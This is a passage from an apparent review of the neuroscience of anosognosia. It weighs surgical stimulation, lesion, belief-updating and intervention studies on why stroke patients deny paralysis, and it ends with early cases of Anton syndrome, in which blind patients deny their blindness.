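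Strokes are poor evidence on this question because they are usually large. Karnath and Baier cite a review of 83 published cases of anosognosia, only 17 of which had damage restricted to a single cortical area. The middle cerebral artery supplies much of the premotor cortex and the insula, so one blockage can damage both. Damage to one area could then appear to cause denial when damage to a nearby area is the actual cause.

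### Stopping the hand during surgery

Surgeons who remove a tumour near areas that control movement or speech often keep the patient awake for part of the operation. To learn which areas to spare, they apply a weak current to the surface of the brain, which briefly disrupts a small area of tissue, and watch what the patient can no longer do. In *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness*, Fornia, Puglisi and colleagues (2020) used this procedure to stop a patient's hand and find out whether the patient noticed.

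They tested 12 people with slow-growing tumours in the left hemisphere. None had problems with movement, sensation or language before the operation, and the tumours lay at least a centimetre from the areas under study. Each patient repeatedly grasped, turned and released a small cylindrical handle with the right thumb and index finger, in their own rhythm and without seeing the hand. Eight of them also reported on each turn as they went, saying "OK" if they completed it without difficulty and "STOP" if something went wrong.

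The day before the operation, a neuropsychologist trained the patients to report a failed movement by jamming the handle at random. The neuropsychologist jammed it again in the operating theatre just before the stimulation began. Every patient reported the blockage correctly, so they could detect a failed movement without seeing the hand, at least when the cause was mechanical.

The surgeons then stimulated 47 sites for two to five seconds at a time, in the premotor cortex in some patients and in the hand area of the somatosensory cortex in others. The researchers chose the somatosensory area as a control because disrupting it also stops the hand. Stimulation completely stopped the hand at 27 sites, 17 premotor and 10 somatosensory, and recordings from two hand muscles confirmed that their activity had dropped. Movement always resumed when the current stopped.

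| Area stimulated | Patients | When they reported | Usable trials in which the hand stopped | Trials reported as normal movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premotor cortex | 4 | During stimulation | 9 | 8 |
| Premotor cortex | 4 | Just afterwards | 4 | 4 |
| Somatosensory cortex | 4 | During stimulation | 10 | 0 |

When the premotor cortex was disrupted, patients nearly always kept saying "OK" while their hand was still. Disrupting the somatosensory cortex also stopped the hand, but patients then said "STOP" every time, so losing the movement was not enough to make them unaware of the loss.

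Stimulating the premotor cortex can also disturb speech, which would make a running commentary unreliable. The researchers therefore tested four more patients without commentary, asking them immediately after the current stopped, "Did you correctly execute the motor task?" All four said yes. Their answers also make it less likely that the first group had kept saying "OK" out of habit. Patients also showed no tendency to repeat themselves when the surgeons stimulated the same sites during counting and naming tasks.

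During the running commentaries, premotor stimulation sometimes stopped speech as well as the hand, and the researchers excluded those trials. They give the number as four in one passage and six in another, but four fits their total of 17. When these patients could speak again, they too reported that they had moved normally.

The difference between the two areas was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the test treated every trial as independent, even though one patient gave four of the 12 false reports. Counting patients instead of trials avoids this problem. All eight patients with premotor stimulation gave at least one false report, and none of the four with somatosensory stimulation did. If the area made no difference, this split would occur by chance about once in 500 times.

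### What the stimulation leaves open

Twelve patients is a small group. The opening in each patient's skull exposed only one of the two areas, so no patient had both tested, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Patients who correctly said "STOP" under somatosensory stimulation may have been reporting tingling in the hand rather than noticing that it had stopped. Stimulating the somatosensory cortex can cause such tingling, and *Object-oriented hand dexterity and grasping abilities*, a review of hand tasks used in brain surgery, notes that the patients had been trained to report any sensations the current produced. A 2018 study cited by Fornia and colleagues makes this less worrying. Michel Desmurget and colleagues halted voluntary hand movements by stimulating the parietal cortex, further back in the brain, and all of their patients knew that they could not move.

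The most important gap, which the researchers acknowledge, is the lack of catch trials, in which the handle is jammed during stimulation. At 20 of the 47 sites, the current did not stop the hand, so a patient who said "OK" was right. Stimulation at some of those sites could have disabled the monitor, but with no failure to detect, nobody would have known. Jamming the handle would have revealed it. The experiment could therefore find areas that both move the hand and help to notice when it stops, but not areas that only notice when it stops.

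The current may also have affected more than the tissue under the probe. Fornia and colleagues used brain maps to estimate which nerve fibres ran through the premotor sites, and compared them with the fibres that strokes had probably damaged in five anosognosic patients. Both sets included long bundles that link the frontal lobe to the parietal and temporal lobes, whereas the fibres beneath the somatosensory sites mostly ran a short distance to the neighbouring motor cortex. The premotor cortex might therefore compare expected with actual movement, as the researchers think, or the comparison might depend on communication between several regions that the current interrupted at one end.

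The result is hard to explain if people with anosognosia miss their paralysis because they lack feedback. When the hand was out of sight and the somatosensory cortex was disrupted, patients should have had little evidence that the hand was still, yet they noticed that it was. Some sensation may have remained, since the probe affected only a small area. A comparator might also treat the loss of an expected sensation as a mismatch. The findings do not rule out Heilman's theory that the intention to move is missing, because nobody measured whether patients were still trying to turn the handle while the current was on. They probably were, since the task was voluntary and they reported completing turns.

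The surgical results also agree less closely with Berti's lesion study than they appear to, although both involve the premotor cortex. Karnath and Baier place Berti's finding in the dorsal (upper) part, but the effective sites in the surgical patients were in the ventral (lower) part, towards its upper edge.

Fornia and colleagues call for confirmation in a larger group. Earlier work by an overlapping team provides some indirect support. When people tried to move a mechanically immobilised limb, activity in the ventral premotor cortex increased, as it should if that region detects the mismatch. In 2009, Desmurget's group found the opposite mistake when they stimulated the premotor cortex of resting patients, whose limbs moved without their noticing. The patients may have missed the movement because they never intended it and so had no prediction to compare it with, or because the current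 had disabled the monitor.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that disrupting a small part of the premotor cortex can both stop a movement and keep the person from noticing that it stopped. This is a common-cause failure, and it lasts only while the current is on.

### Damage to connections

Denying a paralysis for weeks is a more persistent problem than missing a pause of a few seconds, and the largest lesion study links it to wider damage. In *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome*, Pacella, Foulon and colleagues (2019) studied 174 patients with right-hemisphere strokes and severe paralysis of the left arm. Of these, 95 had anosognosia (a score of 2 or 3 on the Bisiach scale), and 79 mentioned their paralysis without prompting. On average, examiners tested them five to six weeks after the stroke.

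The researchers looked at damaged connections as well as damaged tissue, because a small lesion in the white matter, the bundles of fibres beneath the cortex, can cut off undamaged regions. They drew each patient's lesion on a standard brain and overlaid it on maps of the fibre bundles in healthy people to estimate the probability that the lesion had severed each bundle. This estimate is indirect because they did not trace the patients' own fibres.

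Anosognosia was associated with damage to the insula, the tip of the temporal lobe and the striatum, a deep structure that helps to select and start actions. It was also associated with severed connections in three networks:

- The premotor loop links the striatum and the inferior frontal gyrus, on the side of the frontal lobe, with the pre-supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare actions.
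- The limbic system supports emotion and memory. The severed bundle here was the cingulum, which connects the amygdala and hippocampus with the cingulate gyrus.
- The ventral attention network draws attention to important events that a person was not expecting. The severed bundle was the third branch of the superior longitudinal fasciculus, which runs between the parietal-temporal junction and the lower frontal lobe.

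To measure how much each damaged region and connection contributed, the researchers began with a model that used only the patients' age, education, lesion size, time since the stroke and other symptoms, including neglect. They then added the regions and connections and calculated a Bayes factor, which is how many times better the data fit the larger model than the smaller one. Adding the insula alone gave a factor of 1.22, which is close to no evidence. Adding the striatum gave 3.22. The four severed bundles gave factors from 180 for the connection between the frontal lobe and the striatum to 571 for the attention bundle. The best-fitting model combined all four bundles with the three damaged regions.

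Pacella and colleagues conclude that no single network can fully explain anosognosia. They think a fault in monitoring movement has to combine with trouble in noticing what is important and in updating beliefs about oneself. Their group results support this but do not show that each patient had all three faults. If damage to one network caused denial in some patients and damage to another caused it in others, all three networks would still improve the prediction of who had anosognosia. The anosognosic patients also had worse neglect, weaker short-term memory and slightly more severe paralysis than the others. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but such adjustments are rarely complete.

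A smaller study found a similar pattern with much rougher data. In *Multiple Network Disconnection in Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, Monai, Bernocchi and colleagues (2020) traced the lesions of 28 anosognosic patients from images published in the medical literature onto a standard brain. They compared these with lesions from 35 stroke patients who had weakness or paralysis but no reported anosognosia. No region was damaged significantly more often in the anosognosic group, but that group had more widespread disconnection, which affected the insula, the parietal-temporal junction, much of the prefrontal cortex and some of the same bundles that Pacella's group had identified.

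The failure to find a critical region is weak evidence that none exists. Published pictures often show only one or two slices of the brain, so the lesions traced from them had gaps and were on average about a third the size of those in the comparison group. The study could easily have missed a region that was damaged more often in the anosognosic patients. Their wider disconnection is more interesting, because smaller lesions should have severed fewer connections. But 22 of the 28 anosognosic patients had neglect, compared with 12 of the 35 others, and the researchers could not adjust for it, so some of the disconnection may reflect neglect. They had also not formally tested the comparison group for anosognosia.

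The two studies disagree about a detail that matters for Berti's explanation, which requires the supplementary motor area to survive so that patients can still plan movements. Monai and colleagues found that this area and the pre-supplementary area were spared, but they caution that damage to a nearby bundle of nerve fibers could still have disconnected them. Pacella's group found that losing connections to the pre-supplementary area, among others, predicted anosognosia. Patients with that damage may have more trouble forming a plan, or they may form one that the rest of the network cannot check.

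The surgical patients had working limbic and attention networks, or at least no one was stimulating them, and they still did not notice that the hand had stopped. A momentary error therefore does not require damage to all three networks, though a lasting one may. A patient whose premotor monitor has failed could still learn of the paralysis by looking at the arm, dropping a cup or listening to a doctor, unless other damage prevents that evidence from changing the patient's belief. This would also explain the New York patients who admitted that they had failed to move the arm but continued to deny that it was paralysed. On this account, they had detected the failure through the monitor or by sight, but other damage kept it from changing their belief about the arm.

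### Is the right hemisphere special?

All the large lesion studies of anosognosia have used patients with right-hemisphere damage, but surgeons induced the condition by stimulating the left hemisphere with an electrode. Fornia and colleagues suggest that each hemisphere monitors the hand it controls. If so, damage to either side should cause unawareness about equally often.

Simioni, Basilico and Gandola (2025), in *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions*, reviewed 25 studies to see how often anosognosia follows left-hemisphere damage. Estimates from the group studies ranged from 3.6% to 50%. Among all the patients tested, the pooled rate was 12% to 15%, depending on the method of assessment. But 145 of the 640 patients were not tested, mostly because they had language problems. Large left-hemisphere strokes often impair speech, so the untested patients may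 be the ones most likely to be unaware of their deficits. Leaving them out could lower the estimate considerably. In one study, a picture-based test found signs of anosognosia in 40% of patients, while a spoken interview identified only 10%.

Those figures do not show that the true rate is 40%, because people may overrate themselves on the picture test while admitting in an interview that an arm is weak. The test asks patients to rate how well they could perform particular actions. The Swiss patients with right-hemisphere strokes also overrated themselves on it while admitting weakness, so a fair comparison has to use the same test for strokes on both sides of the brain.

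Researchers can avoid some of these problems by injecting a barbiturate that anaesthetises one hemisphere at a time, as Adair's group did before epilepsy surgery. In one early study, all eight patients remembered the paralysis after an injection on the left, and none remembered it after an injection on the right. Later studies found a smaller difference, though unawareness was still usually more common after injections on the right. Simioni and colleagues list studies in which the rates for the right and left hemispheres were 94% and 86%, 80% and 59%, and 66% for both. When patients are questioned only after the drug has worn off, they could also fail to report the paralysis because they have forgotten it.

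Some researchers argue that left-hemisphere cases occur in people whose hemispheres have reversed roles. Baier and colleagues found one such patient in a group of 66. She was right-handed and had severe anosognosia after a large left-hemisphere stroke, but her speech was normal, and a brain scan showed that she used her right hemisphere for language. Reversal convincingly explains her case, but probably not most others. In a study by Pedersen and colleagues, 95% of left-hemisphere patients with anosognosia were right-handed, the same proportion as among those without it. However, handedness is only a rough guide to how a brain is organised, and few of the studies scanned patients to check.

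In *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial* (2026), Guido Gainotti accepts that the bias is real and argues that neither language problems nor neglect can fully account for it. The barbiturate studies still tend to show a difference, and some patients deny their weakness even when an examiner holds the limb on their right, where neglect should not hide it.

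Gainotti (2023), in *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect*, proposes that language has made the left hemisphere's work more conscious and deliberate, while the right hemisphere works more automatically. People would then be less likely to notice the loss of any right-hemisphere function, even if that hemisphere contained no centre for self-awareness. He reasoned that if the right hemisphere had a special role in awareness of the self, patients should be less aware of paralysis than of spatial neglect, because paralysis affects their own body. If automatic processing were responsible, they should be less aware of neglect than of paralysis.

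He found five studies that had tested awareness of both weakness and neglect in the same patients, and unawareness of neglect was more common in all five. In one, 29% of right-hemisphere patients were unaware of their weakness, and 50% of those assessed for neglect were unaware of their neglect. In another, 10 patients were unaware of their neglect but knew about their weakness, and only two showed the reverse.

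This is reasonable evidence against a general loss of self-awareness, but weaker support for Gainotti's theory. Neglect is harder to discover than paralysis because a person who ignores the left side of a page doesn't see what is missing, while a person with a paralysed arm keeps failing at ordinary tasks. This simpler explanation would hold even if both hemispheres worked equally consciously. Gainotti also allows that denial of paralysis may be a by-product of severe neglect in some patients. A stronger test would compare unawareness of equally obvious deficits after damage to the left and right hemispheres.

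The lesion studies suggest another explanation for the bias. Each hemisphere could have its own premotor monitor, as the surgical results imply. The network that draws attention to unexpected events, however, lies more in the right hemisphere, as Gainotti notes in his discussion of neglect. Damage on either side could then make a person miss a failed movement, but damage on the right would more often keep them from discovering the paralysis in other ways. No one has tested this directly. Pacella's group studied only right-hemisphere patients, and Simioni and colleagues found no large study comparing the lesions of left-hemisphere patients with and without anosognosia. In the cases reported by then, the damage overlapped with the areas implicated on the right, including the frontal and parietal lobes, the insula and the basal ganglia, which include the striatum.

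## Denial of paralysis: why the belief survives the evidence, and what changes it

A damaged comparator could explain why a patient doesn't notice that an arm has failed to rise, but not why the same patient still expects to walk after weeks of falls. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou raise this objection to purely motor theories, although their own experiments support one. If falls don't change the belief, something besides the comparator must be at fault. According to Kirsch, Mathys and colleagues (2021), in *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now*, anosognosic patients fall more often than other stroke patients and also hear about the paralysis from doctors and relatives.

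Many patients defend the belief when challenged. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* describes people who blame a sprain or fracture for the motionless arm and give more elaborate explanations as the examiner presses them. The same people may complain accurately of back pain or a hernia. Many researchers therefore regard the belief as a delusion, a false belief held against clear evidence. They have tried to explain its persistence by the patient's motives, a fault in reasoning, and the weight the brain gives to new evidence.

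### Motivated denial

Weinstein and Kahn argued in the 1950s that patients who denied a disability had been perfectionists or unable to tolerate weakness before their illness. Such a motive would easily explain why the belief lasts, since every fall is evidence for the same painful conclusion and the patient has the same reason to reject it each time. The theory dominated the field for more than three decades.

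The motivational account does not easily explain why denial more often follows damage to the right hemisphere. A right-handed person has at least as much reason to deny paralysis of the right hand as of the left. Weinstein himself accepted in later work with Friedland that motives alone could not account for this asymmetry. He came to think that disrupted connections in the brain also make patients less able to appreciate the emotional importance of their condition. Denial also does not reliably protect patients from distress, since one study found depression equally often in patients with and without anosognosia.

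In *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, Besharati, Forkel and colleagues (2014) tested whether emotion affects awareness. Eight anosognosic and eight aware patients took a sentence-completion test unrelated to movement. In the easy part, they supplied the obvious last word of a sentence, and the experimenter praised them. In the hard part, they supplied a word that made no sense, and the experimenter told them they were doing badly. Before and after each part, the patients answered seven questions about their abilities, such as whether they could wave with the left hand or tie a knot.

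After the criticism, the anosognosic group's awareness improved by about 2.6 points out of 7 on average. Praise did not improve it. One woman who had insisted she could clap then said, "I don't think I can move this arm now, it feels weak." Two other patients who received the criticism first showed the same pattern. The effect was brief. One to three days later, the patients' scores on a standard awareness scale were no better than before the experiment.

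The result is hard to count for or against motivated denial, because the theory could predict either outcome. Criticism might break down a defence or give the patient more reason to keep it up. The result does count against another emotional explanation, that right-hemisphere damage removes the capacity for negative feelings, because the anosognosic patients reported feeling less happy after criticism than after praise. The criticism may also have made them more modest about everything. The researchers checked for this by asking about drawing as well as movement, but only one of the three patients in that check had anosognosia for hemiplegia.

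### The two-factor theory

Davies, Aimola Davies and Coltheart, in *Anosognosia and the two-factor theory of delusions* (2005), apply to anosognosia a theory that philosophers and psychologists had developed for other delusions. The theory is easiest to see in Capgras delusion, the belief that an impostor has replaced a familiar person. The first factor explains where the idea comes from. A familiar face no longer produces the usual bodily response, so a husband looks right but feels like a stranger. Some people with brain damage lose this response without coming to believe in impostors, so the theory adds a second factor, an impaired ability to evaluate beliefs, which stops the person from rejecting the idea.

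In denial of paralysis, the first factor could be poor feedback from the paralysed side, and the second some cognitive impairment. Neither alone would leave a patient unaware of the paralysis. A patient with poor feedback but sound judgement would work out from the falls, and from the doctors, that the arm and leg do not move. If the feedback were good, the patient would never form the false belief, even with poor judgement.

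Some evidence fits a two-factor account. In 2013, Vocat and two colleagues found that anosognosic patients were overconfident and inflexible on a verbal information-gathering task, which suggests a problem with belief that extends beyond movement. Earlier lesion results from Vocat's group also suggest two stages, because persistent denial was associated with damage beyond the insula and nearby structures. *The ABCs of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, a summary of that earlier study, reports that the researchers themselves proposed a two-factor account. But patients with additional damage also have more deficits of every kind, so the finding does not identify the second factor.

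A general fault in evaluating beliefs might also be expected to make patients wrong about many things. *Phenomenology and neural correlates of implicit and emergent motor awareness* (Moro, Pernigo and colleagues, 2011) reports that four of the 12 anosognosic patients studied were fully aware of their deficits in areas other than movement. A defender of the theory can reasonably reply that weak belief evaluation causes false beliefs only where a misleading experience suggests them. But this makes the second factor hard to test, because patients could have it and show no sign of it outside the delusion.

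Philosophers also dispute whether delusions need a second factor. Noordhof and Sullivan-Bissett (2021) argue that it is redundant. On their one-factor view, a strange enough experience can lead to a delusion in someone whose reasoning is within the normal range. The neuroscientist Philip Corlett has challenged the two-factor theory's evidence from Capgras delusion, and *Measles, magic and misidentifications* defends the theory against him. Denial of paralysis is hard for the one-factor view to explain. The patient has a misleading experience when trying to move, but the belief also survives falls and conversations in which the patient is not trying to move the arm.

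### Belief updating and precision

Fotopoulou, the neuroscientist Karl Friston and their colleagues treat the problem as one of learning. In Bayesian models of the brain, a person holds a belief with a certain precision, which is the inverse of uncertainty, and new evidence arrives with a precision of its own. The new belief lies between the old belief and the evidence:

new belief = old belief + w × (evidence − old belief)

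The weight w is the precision of the evidence divided by the sum of the two precisions. It runs from 0, where the person ignores the evidence, to 1, where the person adopts it completely.

Suppose a woman with a paralysed left arm rates her ability to put on a pair of gloves at 8 out of 10. She tries, fails, and rates the attempt at 1. The evidence is 7 points below her belief, and how far she lowers her belief depends on the precision of the belief and the precision of the evidence.

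| Precision of old belief | Precision of evidence | Weight w | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 8 − 5.6 = 2.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 8 − 3.5 = 4.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 8 − 1.4 = 6.6 |

In the last row, she has seen herself fail and still thinks she could manage fairly well. She follows the rule correctly, and her mistake comes entirely from the precisions she puts into it. On this theory, damage to the insula and basal ganglia makes signals about the body's present state imprecise, so beliefs from before the stroke dominate.

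Repeated failure is a harder test of the idea. In the standard version of the rule, precisions add up, so the woman in the last row holds her new belief of 6.6 with a precision of 5. If she keeps failing in the same way, her estimate drops to 4.1 after five attempts in total and to 2.2 after 20. For her estimate to still be 7 after 20 failures, her initial belief would have to be 120 times as precise as the evidence from each attempt. A moderately stubborn belief is therefore not enough to explain weeks of denial. Either the evidence must have almost no weight, or each failure must be left out of the calculation, perhaps because the patient forgets it or treats it as an exception.

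The rule also depends only on the ratio between the two precisions, so a patient with weak evidence and a patient with an unusually firm belief can end up with the same estimate. The first resembles someone with a fault in feedback, and the second someone with a fault in evaluating beliefs, so the Bayesian account can restate much of the two-factor theory in numbers. Kirsch and colleagues criticise earlier multi-factor theories for simply adding separate deficits together. They propose that attention, sensation and belief all act on the same quantity, precision. Besharati, Crucianelli and Fotopoulou (2014) call the model speculative in *Restoring awareness*.

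### Learning from a failed attempt

To test the model, Kirsch and colleagues asked patients to predict, attempt and judge three everyday two-handed actions: putting on gloves, cutting food with a knife and fork, and buttoning a shirt. They recruited 26 patients from stroke wards in London, 11 with anosognosia and 15 who were aware of their paralysis. All had right-hemisphere damage and a paralysed left side.

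Each patient first rated from 0 to 10 how well they could perform the action in their current state. They then had up to a minute to try it, rated how well they had done, and rated again how well they could do it. Each time, they also said how confident they were. Patients did this once with the object 30 centimetres to the left of the midline and, after a break, again with a different object 30 centimetres to the right. The researchers expected neglect of the left side to make failures there harder to notice and to learn from.

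Before trying, the anosognosic patients rated themselves far higher than the aware patients did, on both the left and the right. After trying, most of them recognised that they had failed, about equally well on both sides. Neglect therefore did not stop them from noticing the failure, at least when the experimenter drew their attention to the task.

In the final rating, most patients moved back towards their original belief about the left side, and only three kept to the lower rating. For the right side, most stayed close to what they had just observed, and only three raised their estimates again. The rise was significant on the left (p = 0.003) but not on the right (p = 0.18), and the difference between the sides was just significant (p = 0.04). One patient explained a failure with the gloves by saying that it "would be no problem" at home.

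The researchers then compared the final ratings with the predictions of two versions of the updating rule. The first used each patient's confidence ratings as the precisions. The second replaced w with 1/(1 + n), where n was the patient's score on standard tests of neglect, so that patients with more neglect would learn less. On the right, neither version's predictions differed significantly from the patients' ratings. On the left, the confidence version predicted more learning than took place, and the neglect version's predictions were closer to the ratings.

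This is only modest support for the Bayesian account. The neglect score ran from 0 to 100, and if it entered the formula on that scale, a score of 9 would reduce the weight of the evidence to a tenth. The neglect version would then predict that most patients with neglect learn almost nothing. That is roughly what happened on the left, but many other theories would predict it too. Each patient made only one attempt per side, so the experiment could not follow learning over repeated failures, which would be the hardest test of the model.

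Neglect also does not answer the main question. The anosognosic patients began with inflated beliefs about both sides, and their neglect was not clearly worse than that of the aware patients, though they did somewhat worse on one of the tests. Neglect may help sustain denial in people who already have it, but Kirsch and colleagues do not offer it as a full explanation.

They interpret the findings more broadly to mean that patients can accept a failure "here and now" without applying it to other times and places. The remark about gloves fits this well, and so do the New York patients who admitted a failed movement but not the paralysis. The ratings are less direct evidence, because the final question asked what patients could do in their current state, not what they could do at home or next week. Still, treating each failure as an exception would explain how a belief can survive 20 failures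 even if the patient notices every one.

### Cold water in the ear

Putting cold water in a patient's ear can temporarily restore awareness of the paralysis. Stefano Cappa and colleagues reported this effect in 1987, and Gilles Rode and colleagues found the same in 1992. The water stimulates the vestibular system, which senses balance and head position.

Jenkinson and Fotopoulou describe a possible mechanism in which strong vestibular stimulation briefly drives the surviving parts of the movement comparator hard enough to make them work again. The vestibular system sends signals to the insula and the premotor cortex, which may contain the comparator. But the stimulation also relieves neglect for a time, so it might instead help patients attend to the left side of the body. Either way, the temporary recovery shows that the stroke has not destroyed everything these patients need to recognise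 the paralysis. The recovery is also hard to reconcile with a purely psychological defence, because cold water should not change a patient's wish to be well.

A patient who recognises the paralysis during stimulation could in principle remember it after the effect wears off. If the denial returns, either the patient did not retain the insight or no longer treats it as evidence against the older belief. Other kinds of stimulation have worked no better. In a 2012 study of five patients, Nicoletta Beschin and colleagues tried moving visual patterns, prism glasses and electrical stimulation of the nerves through the skin. Only one patient's awareness improved, and the improvement was temporary.

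### Watching oneself on video

Fotopoulou and three colleagues published the first report of a lasting recovery after an intervention in 2009, and Besharati and colleagues retell the case in their review. The patient, LM, was a 76-year-old woman with complete paralysis of the left arm after a right-hemisphere stroke. She said she could walk and clap, and she described washing and dressing herself without help, none of which had happened.

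The researchers filmed her as they asked the usual questions. When the examiner told her to reach out with her left hand, she reached with her right and fell silent. When prompted, she admitted using the wrong hand, but did nothing when asked to use the left. The researchers then played her 90 seconds of the recording. She said at once that she had not been very realistic and that the video had changed her mind. She was still aware of the paralysis a month later.

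Seeing the arm cannot by itself explain the change, because patients usually still deny the paralysis when someone moves the arm into their good field of view. The researchers suggest two explanations. LM may have been better at judging her body from the outside, as other people saw it. Or it may have mattered that she was not trying to move while she watched. On the comparator theory, an attempt to move generates a prediction that the arm will rise, and this prediction misleads the patient. Watching a recording involves no attempt, so there is no such prediction to conflict with the sight of the motionless arm. The video showed LM both from the outside and after the event, so the case cannot separate these explanations.

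Her depression score rose after she regained awareness, and she later said that while she was unaware she had kept hoping that she could move. These could be signs of motivated denial, but the low mood may have been a response to learning that she was paralysed. Her memory of hoping is also uncertain evidence, because it concerns a period when her reports about herself were unreliable.

LM's case shows that lasting recovery from severe anosognosia is possible, so at least one such patient could still store and keep a correct belief about her body. It is much weaker evidence that the video caused the recovery. Many patients recover without treatment in the first days and weeks, although her immediate change of mind makes a coincidence less likely. The case also cannot show how often the method works, since clinicians have little reason to publish cases in which the video had no effect.

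Two more patients have since regained awareness after watching themselves on video. *Metacognition and Perspective-Taking in Alzheimer's Disease* reports that one had the first session 15 days after the stroke and the other 89 days after. The later case is stronger evidence that the video helped, because spontaneous recovery is less common by then. But both patients also received emotional support, which may have contributed, and the improvement did not automatically extend to every activity.

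A controlled study of schizophrenia gives another reason for caution. In 2012 Anthony David and colleagues showed videos to 40 people with the condition. About half watched themselves during a psychotic episode, and the rest watched an actor portraying the same symptoms. Insight improved in both groups, with no clear difference between them. If the same were true of anosognosia, a video of another paralysed patient might work too. A trial could test this by comparing the two kinds of video with conversation and support alone.

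### Asking from another person's viewpoint

Some patients acknowledge more of their disability when the examiner rephrases the question. In 2004 Anthony Marcel and colleagues asked patients to rate how well they could do things in their present state, compared with their normal ability. The researchers then asked how well the examiner would manage "if I were in your present state". Both questions are about the patient's own disability, but some patients rated the examiner much lower than themselves. Some also admitted more when the examiner asked about the arm in a confiding, childish way: "Is it ever naughty? Does it ever not do what you want?"

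*Awareness is in the eye of the observer* (2022) confirms the effect of viewpoint in a larger group. In its first experiment, 17 anosognosic patients were more aware of their paralysis when they answered from a third-person perspective than from their own. The change of perspective made no significant difference to 17 patients without anosognosia. In the second experiment, the participants judged the abilities of someone acting as a patient. The anosognosic patients tended to be less accurate than the others, but not significantly so, and changing the perspective did not improve their accuracy.

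These results are difficult to explain if information about the paralysis never gets past the senses or the comparator. A patient who can say that the examiner would be unable to walk "in your present state" must have some information about that state, but it may not come from the paralysed limbs. A person in a hospital bed who has heard about the stroke many times could infer that someone in this position would have trouble walking. One patient described in a review by Besharati and colleagues reasoned this way. She was not sure that she had had a stroke, but supposed that she must have because the doctors were the experts. Such a patient has accepted what others say about her, even though it still conflicts with her own experience.

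Some patients also misjudge disability in other people. Moro and colleagues asked 11 of their patients about another person with hemiplegia, who sat in front of them in a wheelchair. Four overrated only themselves, but seven also made mistakes about the other person. Some patients may therefore have a wider problem judging disability, while others misjudge only their own.

### Implicit awareness

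A patient's behaviour can also contradict what the patient says about the paralysis. Some patients say they can walk but never try to leave their beds, while others admit that they are paralysed and then try to stand up. Reaction times offer a more controlled measure of implicit awareness. In 2007 Nardone and colleagues found that anosognosic patients responded more slowly to words related to paralysis, which suggests that the words had some significance for them. In a verbal test by Fotopoulou and colleagues in 2010, six of seven anosognosic patients showed signs of implicit awareness.

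Moro and colleagues looked for it in how their 12 patients picked up five objects that people normally lift with both hands, including a large basin, a saucepan and a tray of six glasses. People with two working hands grip such an object at both ends, but someone with only one has to grip it near the middle to hold it level. The researchers first asked how many hands the patient would use, and all 12 said two. They then asked the patient to lift the object and measured how far the right hand was from the right-hand end, with 0% at the end and 50% at the centre.

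Seven patients gripped the objects near the right-hand end, as if the left hand were about to take the other side. Five others moved their grip inwards by an average of more than 25%, the researchers' threshold for a sign of implicit awareness. They had said they would use both hands but then prepared to use one. Five aware patients with neglect all gripped the objects close to the centre, so neglect alone did not cause the grip near the end.

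The figure of five out of 12 depends on the cut-off. One of the five averaged 25.2%, and all five averaged less than most of the aware patients, who averaged between 43% and 50%. Another patient averaged only 18%, but gripped the two longest objects well towards the centre and the tray and saucepan at the very end. Some of the shifts may also have a simpler explanation. Each patient lifted every object four times, and someone who feels a heavy basin tip over may move the hand inwards on the next lift without any knowledge, conscious or otherwise, of a paralysed arm.

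A second task tested for emergent awareness, in which patients acknowledge a deficit only when they try to act. The patients attempted two-handed actions such as tying a knot and dealing cards, and the researchers recorded whether they admitted the difficulty before, during or after the attempt. Three of the 12 patients scored high enough to count as having emergent awareness, but the cut-off was the top quarter of the group, so the method guaranteed a result of about three.

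Patients who did well on one task tended to do badly on the other (r = −0.68), and none of the three with emergent awareness was among the five with implicit awareness. Two of the patients who most readily described their failures had gripped every object at the extreme end. The negative correlation suggests that implicit awareness is not just a weaker form of spoken awareness, too faint for the patient to report, since the scores should then have risen and fallen together. A twelfth patient, PS, did not fit the usual pattern. He showed almost full awareness of his paralysis when interviewed, but he said he would lift the objects with two hands and reached for them accordingly.

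Information about the paralysis may thus reach the systems that guide the healthy hand without reaching speech, and in PS it seems to have reached speech without guiding the hand. Moro and colleagues caution that their comparisons have little statistical power because they involve so few patients. Beccherle and colleagues describe a larger study, in which an international group gave a 40-item test to 131 people with right-hemisphere strokes, and explicit and implicit awareness also emerged as separate components. Some of that separation could come from the method, because answers to questions tend to agree with each other, as do observations of behaviour, whatever the patient knows.

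## Anton syndrome: blindness that the patient denies

People with Anton syndrome are blind but say that they can see. Someone with a paralysed arm can look to check whether it has moved, but a person who has gone blind cannot check by looking and has to learn of the loss from collisions, failed tasks and other people.

Anton syndrome usually results from damage to both occipital lobes, at the back of the brain, which contain the primary visual cortex. Blindness from damage to the visual cortex, when the eyes still work, is called cortical blindness. The pupils still narrow in bright light because that reflex bypasses the cortex, so an examiner cannot detect the blindness by checking them.

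### A white coat and an exercise book

*Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* (Ferreira, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes a 61-year-old man who came to hospital with a headache and vomiting. Scans showed old damage at the back of his left hemisphere and a new bleed, about 6.5 centimetres across, at the back of the right. He was alert and knew where he was. He could not identify objects by sight but recognised them by touch, so he still knew what they were. He did not blink when something moved suddenly towards his eyes, although his pupils reacted normally. Together with the scans, these signs suggested cortical blindness.

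His condition worsened the next day, and surgeons removed part of the clot. On the fifth day he could give his name, the hospital and the month, and follow simple instructions. He also said that he could see, although he still did not blink at a threat or turn his eyes towards the examiner. When the examiner showed him a pair of scissors, he reported seeing a white coat. Another time he misidentified a watch and, when corrected, insisted that he had been right. About a month after admission he could recognise objects close to his face, and by then admitted that his sight was poor. He still had tunnel vision more than two years later.

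White coats are common in hospitals, so he may have been guessing from context. The doctors had no formal eye examination or cognitive testing to draw on, and they could not rule out delirium.

Goldenberg and colleagues (1995), in *Imagery without perception*, studied a woman left completely blind by strokes in both posterior cerebral arteries, which supply the back of the brain. A scan showed that the strokes had destroyed her primary visual cortex except for small remnants on the left. She denied being blind. Michel, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *When visual metacognition fails*, recount that when an examiner held up a comb, she described a small exercise book. The examiner asked whether the image might come from her memory, and she replied, "I do see that there is an exercise book."

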